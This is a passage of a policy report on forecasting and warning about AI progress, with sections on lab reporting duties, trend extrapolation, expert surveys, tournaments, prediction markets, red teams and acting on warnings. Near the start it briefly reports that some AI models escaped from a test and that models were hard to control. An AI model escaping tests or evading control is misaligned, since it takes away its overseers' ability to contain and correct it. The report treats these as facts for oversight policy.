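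This means Raschka's lags are minimums, as he acknowledges. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on his index, but Anthropic had Fable 5.1 internally for some time before releasing it. By August, Anthropic also had another model that scored slightly higher on the company's own index. Its private lead was therefore probably longer than 64 days. Outsiders can't make the same correction for Moonshot, which may also have better unreleased models.

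A model can also matter before any customer uses it. It could escape from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July, or its developer could use it to speed up its own research.

### Voluntary access, reporting duties and whistleblowers

AI companies can give outside evaluators access to non-public evidence, as Anthropic did for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a reasonable concern. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers can at least tell when a finding rests on evidence they cannot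 see.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. An agency could learn more from such access and reporting than from satellite images. But the company decides what to share and can stop sharing it, and developers with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

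Mandatory reporting would cover developers unwilling to share information voluntarily, at least domestic ones. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send state officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. The developers write these assessments themselves, and the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face fell outside the rules because they rely on this threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. If efficiency does rise sixfold a year, this tenfold cut would offset only about fifteen months of efficiency gains.

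Regulators could instead ask for a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits tied partly to pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that this can rank models in the wrong order. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but a much worse capability score (137 against 149). Companies could also easily make their loss look worse, whereas weakening a model's real abilities would lose them customers. Capability scores are the better trigger, although they are available only after a model has been trained.

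Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log everything their chips do, by user, model and type of work, and let auditors check the logs. They concede that the basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. Nobody has tried this at a large AI company, so the figure is a design target. Companies would also have good reason to worry about leaks, since competitors could learn from the logs what they were working on.

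Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. The Axios article depended on people inside the two companies and disclosed that the models had been hard to control, which the published scores did not show. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but only if their jobs involve assessing or managing such risks. Employees may see only part of a project, exaggerate out of conviction or have a quarrel with their employer. Officials also can't control when leaks happen. They would do best to treat a leak as a reason to ask the company specific questions, which is easier if the law requires it to answer.

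American officials cannot depend on any of these sources for Chinese developers. Moonshot has no duty to report to Washington, and a Chinese employee who talks to foreigners takes a far greater risk than a Californian one. Between releases, American officials must rely on secret collection and on rough estimates of chips and power, which are becoming less informative as algorithms improve.

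## Forecasting when a breakthrough will come

Model tests and chip counts show roughly what a rival can do today. Officials who plan years ahead also need an estimate of when the rival will be able to do more, or how likely that is by a certain year. The four methods that produce such estimates are extending a trend, surveying experts, running a forecasting tournament and opening a prediction market. Scenarios and red teams can raise possibilities that nobody thought to ask the forecasters about, but they don't produce estimates.

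### Extending a trend

A trend forecast needs a measure of progress, a rate of change and a threshold at which the technology starts to matter. The forecaster then works out when the measure will cross the threshold.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, forecasts partly in this way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses as its milestone an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. It measures progress by METR's task length, or time horizon, at 80 percent reliability. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

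The table shows how much those two judgements matter. It assumes a time horizon of three hours in April 2026, 2,000 working hours a year and a steady rate of doubling.

| Time horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | April 2031 | December 2029 |
| One year | August 2030 | June 2029 |

All the dates in the table are calculated from the same starting point, but they differ by almost two years. Kokotajlo's own median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is earlier than any date in the table, presumably because the group's model also allows progress to speed up.

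By August the group was describing the method's weaknesses as "huge". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They still have to guess the threshold, but this measure is closer to what they want to predict.

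Many technologies grow slowly, then fast, then level off, so forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared how well such curves and ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its recent values and changes, predicted the number of papers in various technical fields. S-curves did about as well as ARIMA for most fields, but for a few emerging technologies their percentage error was about a hundred times larger. Forecasters can learn little from early data about where a curve will bend, and by the time the bend is visible, most of the growth has happened.

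Extending a trend takes an analyst a few days, so it is nearly always worth trying when a consistent measure exists. The analyst should show the forecast date under several rates and thresholds, as in the table. The method is of little use for a single event with no series of earlier measurements, such as a first bomb test.

### Surveying experts

In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The result is usually a median date or probability with a spread around it. Anonymity keeps the most senior person from dominating, but the experts can still converge on a shared mistake.

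Few long-term tests of the method exist. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes one that began in 1981 with 18 possible developments in mental health care. The forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time, so this is mild evidence of skill.

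A Delphi survey can take months, and the experts' time is expensive. It makes most sense when there is no useful trend to extend and the relevant knowledge is scattered among specialists who would not otherwise talk to each other. A single expert is a poor substitute because experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a large survey on AI, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

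### Military forecasts from the 1990s for 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, also ran the best-known test of long-range military forecasts. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare from five sources published in or around the 1990s, including a magazine article, a scholar's book and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists each rated the predictions in their own fields. A prediction counted as true if, by 2020, any advanced country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in use, even experimentally. Partly correct predictions earned partial credit.

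The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. A separate study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 had found a similar gap. Forecasts about computing and communications were about 80 percent right, while those about everything else were less than 50 percent right.

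These results are encouraging for a research manager choosing what to fund, but less so for a warning officer. A technology that arrived in 2001 counted as a success, so the test is weak evidence about timing. Kott and Perconti left out vague predictions and removed caveats from others. They also did not count technologies that the forecasters had missed, an omission they call "a far more profound limitation". The list also includes nearly opposite predictions about laser weapons, so one of them was bound to do well.

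They also cite a study that did test timing. In it, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event came within 30 percent of the predicted interval, so something forecast in 2000 for 2020 had to happen between 2014 and 2026. Only 14 percent of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead met this standard, compared with 38 to 39 percent of shorter-range ones. The difference between 76 percent and 14 percent is probably due more to the tests than to the forecasters, because it is much easier to predict that something will exist within 20 years than to predict when it will appear.

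### How to score a probability

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

Suppose that one analyst had given a 10 percent chance of a cheap Chinese model matching the best American ones by early 2025, and another had given 40 percent. If the event happens, the first analyst scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. If it does not, they score 0.01 and 0.16. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. (Some tournaments add the score for the opposite outcome, which doubles all of these figures.)

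A single success doesn't show that the second analyst is better. Over many similar questions, a forecast of 40 percent is more accurate than one of 10 percent only if more than a quarter of the events happen.

Rare events make this problem worse. If 20 independent developments each have a true probability of 5 percent, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them happens. A complacent forecaster who gave each a 1 percent chance would then score better than a good forecaster who gave each 5 percent. Even after 100 such questions, a decade's worth for an office that asks ten a year, the complacent forecaster would score at least as well about a quarter of the time.

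Managers can learn sooner how accurate their forecasters are by asking them to predict earlier steps that happen more often, such as the indicators that a warning office already tracks. They should also check whether events given a 5 percent chance happen about 5 percent of the time across the whole office, since one person will rarely answer enough questions to test this. Both methods are imperfect, because someone who predicts chip purchases well may still be bad at predicting breakthroughs.

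### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same precisely worded questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The organisers score the forecasts for accuracy and combine them, usually giving more weight to people with good records. They may also move the combined forecast further from 50 percent, because if ten people with different evidence each say 70 percent, their combined evidence may justify a higher figure.

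IARPA, the research agency that funded the FUSE programme, held the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams competed on several hundred questions about world affairs. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that uses forecasting in its work, a better way of combining answers helped the Good Judgment Project win. Philip Tetlock, who helped lead that team, and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that it beat a control group by about 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. The team's most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters.

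That is a strong record, even allowing for possible bias in the winner's own account. But most questions concerned elections, conflicts and diplomacy over the following months. Assuming that things will stay roughly as they are often works in those fields, but it can lead to serious errors with a technology that improves tenfold in a year or two.

### Prediction markets

Participants in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the market price implies about a 30 percent chance of the event. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, and buying raises the price.

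American intelligence agencies have had an internal prediction market that used points instead of money. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared its forecasts with those in 41 well-regarded intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014. They turned statements in the reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market. The reports rarely gave numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and wrote down the probability they seemed to imply for each question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the outcome than the ones the analysts inferred from the reports. Reading the reports did not make the analysts' own forecasts more accurate on average.

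*Too soon to tell*, a reply in the same journal, disputes that this shows the market was more accurate. There are reasons for caution. The readers may have misjudged what the reports' authors meant, and only one reader answered 16 of the questions. Market participants could also use news that appeared after a report came out. The reports were also meant to explain what was driving events, and an official who wants to prevent something needs that explanation as well as a probability.

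The agencies never made markets or tournaments a regular part of their reporting. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed people about the reasons and found three main barriers: bureaucratic politics, decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the platforms could be. *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (Stratman, Patel and Scannell, 2023), published by the research organisation MITRE, still urged the agencies to adopt crowd forecasting. But a public forecasting programme that began at CSET and ended up at RAND has since closed, after 3,433 people had made about 200,000 forecasts.

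In public markets that use real money, an intelligence officer who knows about a coming operation could profit by betting on it. In 2026 members of Congress introduced bills to bar intelligence staff from trading on inside information. Insider trades would make the price more accurate, but foreign governments could read the price too. An internal market that uses points avoids most of these problems.

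Tournaments and markets are worth running when an office has a steady supply of questions with clear deadlines and enough people willing to answer them. They could easily pay for themselves, since a missed warning can cost billions. They are poorly suited to questions about a highly secret programme, because they depend on pooling many people's forecasts and few people are cleared to know about it.

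### How forecasters did on AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected too little of AI. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He was more bullish than most of his fellow panelists. One of his mistakes was to think in percentage points, when a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Another was to assume a rate of progress between the slower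 trend before 2024 and the faster one after it.

Forecasters seem to have done better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers 421 people who answered a survey about the year ahead.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
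| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

"Almost everyone" is a slight overstatement, because these forecasters predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly. Todd's forecast, published months later and for a later date, was lower. Most of the forecasters came through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That belief does not seem to explain their accuracy, since those who expected it later did just as well. They probably knew the field and took the recent trend seriously.

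The forecasters' largest error on the benchmarks was on hacking, where their predictions were 20 points too low. That error should worry a warning office most, because hacking was the skill that made Claude Mythos alarming a few months later. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

Forecasters did much worse on mathematical breakthroughs. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, his forecast of a 7 percent chance by December 2027 will have a Brier score of 0.86. The median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60 percent chance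 that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast would have a much better score of 0.16, but it would have done little to prepare anyone for a solution in 2026. Because a forecast with a distant deadline can score well without giving useful warning, warning offices should ask for probabilities at several dates.

Forecasters are also often overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer. Carlini points out in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that, on one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be right whatever happened.

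### Is it 2027 or 2050?

Forecasters still disagree widely about what comes next. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

In November the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved the other way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish forecaster gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

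The two groups' different milestones explain only part of the gap. AI could transform research years before it matched the best lawyers and accountants, but Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They expect automated research to speed up everything else, while the panel evidently expects little or no such effect.

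Their revision depends heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the increase due to AI. They convert this to a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end the speed-up from AI alone would be only about 1.2 times. Much of METR's evidence is secret. However, the panel answered in April and May, before the September mathematics result and METR's estimate, and superforecasters have the worst recent record on AI.

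An official should take 2027 seriously without treating it as settled. Preparations that are cheap or would take years are worth starting even if the early date has only a modest chance of being right. For decisions that can wait, the official could ask both groups what they expect in the next six months and see whose forecasts are more accurate.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can also make the forecasts. In ForecastBench, an ongoing test, language models and people forecast events that have not yet happened, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Leading models had already overtaken the public's median forecast. If the trend continued, the institute expected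 models to match superforecasters around late 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so that result probably understates what the models of late 2026 can do. One reader objected that the test compares a single model's answer with the median of a group of people, which gives the people an advantage. In 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticized a summary of a newer survey for making superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI beating them than the full report did. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but it also recommends combining people with AI.

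A model would appeal to a warning office mainly because it can re-estimate thousands of indicators every morning, which is too much work for a panel of experts. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their forecasts are not independent. A good average score on ordinary questions is also weak evidence that a model can forecast rare breakthroughs. The office should keep dated records of the model's forecasts and score them as it would a person's.

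### Scenarios

Scenario planners write several internally consistent accounts of how a few major uncertainties might turn out. For AI chips, export controls might hold in one account, China might build its own chipmaking machines in another, and better software might make the controls less important in a third. Planners then ask which current policies would fail in each case and what early signs would distinguish the cases. *Global Trends*, the long-range American intelligence report that the government has since abolished, used scenarios like these for whole regions and decades.

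The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and readers often mistake the most vivid one for a prediction. Some contain dates, which makes them easier to check. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*, and Todd therefore ranks it among the most accurate forecasts. But it underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year by then.

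Scenarios are worth a few days of senior officials' time when a plan will run for many years and would be expensive to change. They are a poor choice when someone quickly needs an estimate of when a breakthrough will come. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend using forecasts alongside scenarios and red teams. A scenario can supply the questions, and forecasters can then estimate how likely its early signs are.

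### The CIA's Red Cell

A red team reasons or builds as a rival would. Micah Zenko said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* that it is usually more aggressive than a scenario exercise. Scenario planners mostly come from the organisation doing the planning, which limits how far they depart from its usual thinking.

CIA director William Colby proposed a permanent devil's advocate after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, but nobody ever set it up, according to *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article in the agency's journal. Then, within two days of the September 2001 attacks, director George Tenet created the Red Cell. By Zenko's account, it had six or seven people, deliberately none of them terrorism experts, and Tenet wanted them to "piss off" senior officials. According to an article reposted on the blog Isegoria, their short memos had titles such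 as "The View from Usama's Cave" and carried a distinctive label so that nobody would confuse them with the agency's official analysis.

The Red Cell survived, and Clement writes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that it came to cover most regions and subjects. Zenko found that officials grew used to the unit as it succeeded, which was a problem because it was supposed to disagree. The agency learned to time its memos to the president's schedule, because even a clever memo goes unread if nobody is working on its subject. Readers could still be unsure what to do with a well-timed memo. Philip Mudd, a senior counterterrorism official, would ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?"

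The Red Cell has no accuracy record, and it would be odd to demand one from a unit whose job is to suggest what others have missed. The evidence for its value is therefore testimony, much of it from people who like red teams. Other examples are less favorable. A US Central Command unit imitated the Islamic State, but commanders did not find its work very useful. In the 1990s, a Federal Aviation Administration team repeatedly smuggled weapons past airport screeners, but the agency did little about it. Zenko concludes that a red team is pointless unless the boss wants one.

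### Rebuilding DeepSeek's problem

A technical red team can try to build a technology, not just write memos about it. In 2023 or 2024, officials could have asked one to test whether a Chinese company might train a model as good as the best American ones with the chips that export rules had allowed.

The team would have needed engineers who program chips at a low level, someone who knew Chinese AI companies and someone who could cost the work. It might have gone about it like this:

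1. Fix the constraints. The team gets about 2,000 H800s for two months and may not ask for anything better.
2. Find the bottleneck. On the H800, it is moving data between chips.
3. List the ways around it. The team could rewrite the communication software, design a model that uses only part of itself for each word, or learn from a rival's outputs.
4. Test the most promising ones on a small scale, and measure how much time each saves.
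5. Report the likely cost, the greatest remaining doubt and the signs that a real company was doing the same.

Such a test would have cost about $56,000 plus salaries if it had used one percent of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3, at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. A small test could not prove that the full run would work, since some communication problems appear only with thousands of chips. But it could have shown that a shortage of top chips did not guarantee safety, contrary to what had been assumed.

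The first step matters most because it guards against mirror-imaging. Engineers used to plentiful chips would naturally ask for more of them, but working with the slower ones forces them to look for other methods. The list of methods above benefits from hindsight, and a team in 2023 might have missed the ones that worked. If the team had failed, officials should have concluded only that this one team had not found a way.

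This kind of exercise is worth doing when a government relies on one obstacle to hold a rival back and can recreate that obstacle at home. Chip controls fit that description well, but a secret lithography programme is less suitable because an American team would need years and billions of dollars to repeat the work.

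## Turning a finding into a warning that is acted on

A forecast is useful only if someone changes a plan because of it. Most major wars in the four decades after 1939 began with surprise attacks, and the victims usually had substantial evidence that an attack was coming. Scholars disagree about whether better intelligence would have helped.

### Betts and Dahl on surprise attacks

Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that some intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, judgement wavers, and the reforms that follow one disaster fade before the next. Leaders also dismiss correct estimates, so a failure of intelligence is hard to separate from a failure of policy. His 1982 book *Surprise Attack*, which covers Pearl Harbor, Korea and three Arab-Israeli wars, puts most of the blame on leaders' disbelief. Betts still held this view in 2007, according to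 a book review on the CIA's website.

The usual remedies can cause new problems, because a rule that corrects one mistake can make the opposite mistake more likely. In the 1974 Cyprus crisis, American officials paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, people made largely the reverse mistake and disregarded warning signs that contradicted the finished analysis.

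Disbelief is also reasonable most of the time. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and heard predictions of war every year. The researcher said, "I denied it each time. I was only wrong twice." He was right nearly every year, but he presumably missed both world wars.

Dahl is more hopeful in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*. Much of the earlier research looked only at disasters, but Dahl compares them with attacks that intelligence helped to defeat. Intelligence officers analysed and presented the information they had before both Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. The main difference was that Admiral Chester Nimitz listened before Midway. Dahl concludes that warnings work when they are precise and reach somebody willing to act. General strategic warnings, which leaders often say they want, rarely create urgency.

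The two scholars agree that the recipient matters, but they differ over how much an intelligence agency can influence the recipient. Dahl's comparison is the better evidence because it includes successes. However, Nimitz was attentive because of a recent disaster, a factor outside any agency's control.

### How far this applies to technology

A precise warning of attack gives a place and a time. The nearest equivalent for technology is a tested product with a known price, and by then it may be too late for any response that takes years. Precision about the technology is also not enough if nobody has worked out what it changes. DeepSeek's V3 report was very precise, yet investors took a month to react. Eisenhower had good estimates of Sputnik and still accepted coming second to the Soviet Union.

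Officials also cannot count on the evidence becoming clearer if they wait. The CIA's *Strategic Warning*, a text on military attack, says that signs do not necessarily become more specific in the last days before a war, and that timing is the hardest thing to judge.

In other ways, a warning about technology is less risky to act on than a warning of war. Mobilising an army is expensive every day and may provoke the enemy, whereas repairing software provokes nobody and is useful even if the feared attack never comes. Export controls are closer to mobilisation, since they impose costs at once and give the rival a reason to find substitutes.

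Dahl's advice therefore suits the last few months before an event, when a government can be told about a particular model, as it was with Claude Mythos. Programmes that take years have to start on general warnings, which leaders tend to ignore. An analyst who can't yet describe the event precisely can still be precise about the decision it affects.

### What a usable warning contains

Ikani sets four conditions for a warning to succeed completely. Decision makers must receive it in time to use it, be receptive to it, understand the outcome it describes, and realise that considering a response is their job. A warning can help meet all four conditions if it has the following parts.

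| Part | What it tells the official | A version that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What will happen, in terms that someone can check later | "China is making rapid progress in AI" |
| Probability | How likely it is | "This could happen" |
| Confidence | How good the evidence is | The same tone for a guess and a measurement |
| Date range | How long is left to respond | "In the coming years" |
| Assumption overturned | Which current plan would stop working | A description of the technology alone |
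| Decision at stake | Who must choose what, and by when | "Policymakers should monitor this" |
| What would change the assessment | Which new evidence would raise or lower the probability | "We will continue to follow developments" |

People often confuse probability with confidence. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. An analyst might also give a secret laboratory a 50 percent chance of success while knowing almost nothing about it. More intelligence collection could change the second estimate a lot, so an official may want to pay for it. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, American agencies grade confidence as high, moderate or low, partly to avoid giving a false sense of precision. The grades are subjective, so an analyst should add a sentence describing the evidence.

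Here is how a warning about DeepSeek might have read at the end of 2024. The facts were public by then, but the probabilities are illustrative.

> 30 December 2024. For the Secretary of Commerce and the National Security Adviser. We estimate a 60 percent chance that by 30 June 2025 a Chinese company will sell access to an AI model that matches the best American models now on sale, at less than half their price. The most likely company is DeepSeek, which belongs to the founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Our confidence is moderate. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, published this month, gives a training cost of $5.576 million on Nvidia H800 chips, excluding earlier research and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek's previous model set off a price war among much larger Chinese companies, though the hedge fund may be subsidising the low prices. If a Chinese company succeeds, it would undermine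 our assumption that restricting advanced chips keeps Chinese models well behind. It would not show that the restrictions have no effect, because US rules allowed sales of the H800 to China until late 2023. The Secretary should decide this week whether to have government specialists test V3, which anyone can download, and the results should reach the incoming administration before 20 January. If V3 does well on questions it cannot have seen, we will raise our estimate to 80 percent. If it does badly, we will lower it to 30 percent.

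The percentages must be consistent with each other. They imply a 60 percent chance that V3 does well, because 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. If the analyst privately thought V3 was almost certain to do well, the estimate should already have been close to 80.

Singling out DeepSeek among many Chinese companies is easier in hindsight, and a real analyst might have named Alibaba instead. The claim would still have been useful, because it covers any Chinese company. DeepSeek released R1 three weeks after the date on this warning, which left too little time to rewrite export rules but enough to test V3 and prepare an explanation of the $5.6 million figure.

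A longer warning could include more about the evidence, but officials might not read it. Ikani notes the opposite risk, that analysts lose accuracy when they simplify their findings to persuade busy officials. One answer is to keep the warning to a page and attach the evidence for the official's staff.

### The probability at which action pays

Suppose that preparing for a new technology costs 10 and prevents a loss of 200. If the probability of the loss is p, preparation saves 200p on average, so it is worthwhile when 200p is greater than 10, or when p is above 5 percent. An office that reports only what it considers more likely than not would leave out every danger with a probability between 5 and 50 percent, including many worth preparing for.

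Real preparations are less attractive than this. Each row of the table adds a complication to the row above.

| Complication | Calculation | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 200 | 5% |
| Preparation prevents only half the loss | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Each false alarm costs another 5 in lost trust | (10 + 5) / (100 + 5) | 14% |
| Acting brings a 20 percent chance of an overreaction that costs 50 | (10 + 5 + 10) / (100 + 5) | 24% |

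The first row already includes the money wasted on false alarms. At a probability of exactly 5 percent, a government would prepare 20 times for each real event, spending 200 to save 200. The third row adds the damage to later warnings. If a false alarm makes officials five percentage points less likely to act on the next true warning, and acting on that warning would be worth 100, the false alarm causes a further expected loss of 5. This loss appears in both the numerator and the denominator because the government incurs it only when the event does not happen.

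That damage can be large. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely than it did in October, but none came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, later complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, so he could not sway his colleagues in October, when he was right. This rests on a single report, which Betts received privately from another scholar. According to Ikani, the mistaken American estimate on Iraq was one reason the French and German governments doubted the accurate warnings about Ukraine two decades later. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded and had to leave overland.

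The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) reports that, for natural hazards, a high rate of false alarms weakens people's response over time, but one false alarm usually does not if the public understands why it happened. Ministers may respond differently from the public, but a warning office loses little by sending a short explanation each time a predicted danger fails to appear.

The calculation should include the risk of overreaction because officials choose the response. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models also cut off the organisations that were using them for defence. A 20 percent chance of an overreaction that does 50 in harm adds 10 to the expected cost of acting, as much as the preparation itself costs.

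Officials' incentives also differ from the government's. In an opinion article in The Cipher Brief on why correct intelligence often fails, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer points out that someone who acts on a mistaken warning suffers visible personal consequences. The blame for ignoring a correct one is spread across many people. Suppose an official takes all the blame for a wasted 10 but only a tenth of the blame for a loss of 200. If p is the probability that the warning is correct, the official's expected blame is 10 × (1 − p) for acting and 20p for waiting. The official would therefore wait until p passed 33 percent, although the government should act at 5 percent.

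The threshold falls when the preparation is cheaper or useful for other reasons. A government can also often split the response into steps. If a first step costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 40, it is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 2.5 percent. Testing V3 would have been such a step. The more expensive steps can wait, but only if better evidence is likely to arrive while there is still time to use it.

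All these inputs are guesses, and the analyst should not make them alone. Analysts can estimate the probability, but the officials who would pay for the response know more about its cost and side effects and have the authority to decide how much risk to accept.

### Better prediction or better preparation

Jack Davis argued in *Strategic Warning* (2003), a paper from the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, that warning should be judged by how much damage it helps to avoid. After a surprise, reviewers usually ask how to predict the next one, which Davis thought was the wrong goal. In Davis's account of the attacks of September 2001, intelligence agencies had warned officials of a growing danger and many officials had believed them, but the government had not taken precautions in proportion to the danger.

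Davis compares the problem to protecting a house, whose owner can't know when a burglar will come but can install lights, locks and an alarm. Some scholars of intelligence go further and argue that a prepared government with no specific warning will limit damage better than an unprepared government that has been warned. That seems right for dangers where one preparation covers many cases. It is less convincing for technology, because nobody can prepare for everything, and somebody has to predict well enough to choose what to prepare for.

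Better prediction is worth paying for when it could change a decision. If preparation is worthwhile whenever the chance of disruption is above 5 percent, and two forecasters put that chance at 20 and 40 percent, the government should prepare whichever of them is right, so an expensive study to settle the disagreement would not change what it should do. If their forecasts were 2 and 20 percent, the study might change the decision.

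Langan Riekhof and Lin propose, among other things, writing and rehearsing response plans for particular technologies. A plan for a cheap foreign AI model might name who tests it, who explains it to the public and who reviews the chip rules. The Cipher Brief's article adds that a named person should be responsible for turning warnings into action, since otherwise nobody has to act once the analyst has delivered one. Its author led a company's intelligence team that correctly warned of the 2022 invasion, and the company moved its staff in time. This is modest evidence, because it is one success described by a participant, but rehearsals cost little.

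Langan Riekhof and Lin also want a devil's advocate for policy. This person would challenge officials who had decided that an unlikely danger needed no plan, whereas the CIA's Red Cell challenged analysts' beliefs. Betts counts devil's advocacy among the remedies that create new problems. One likely problem is that colleagues learn to discount someone who is paid to object. The advocate could be useful without winning the argument if given a small, definite power, such as the right to demand a two-page contingency plan and a date for reviewing it.

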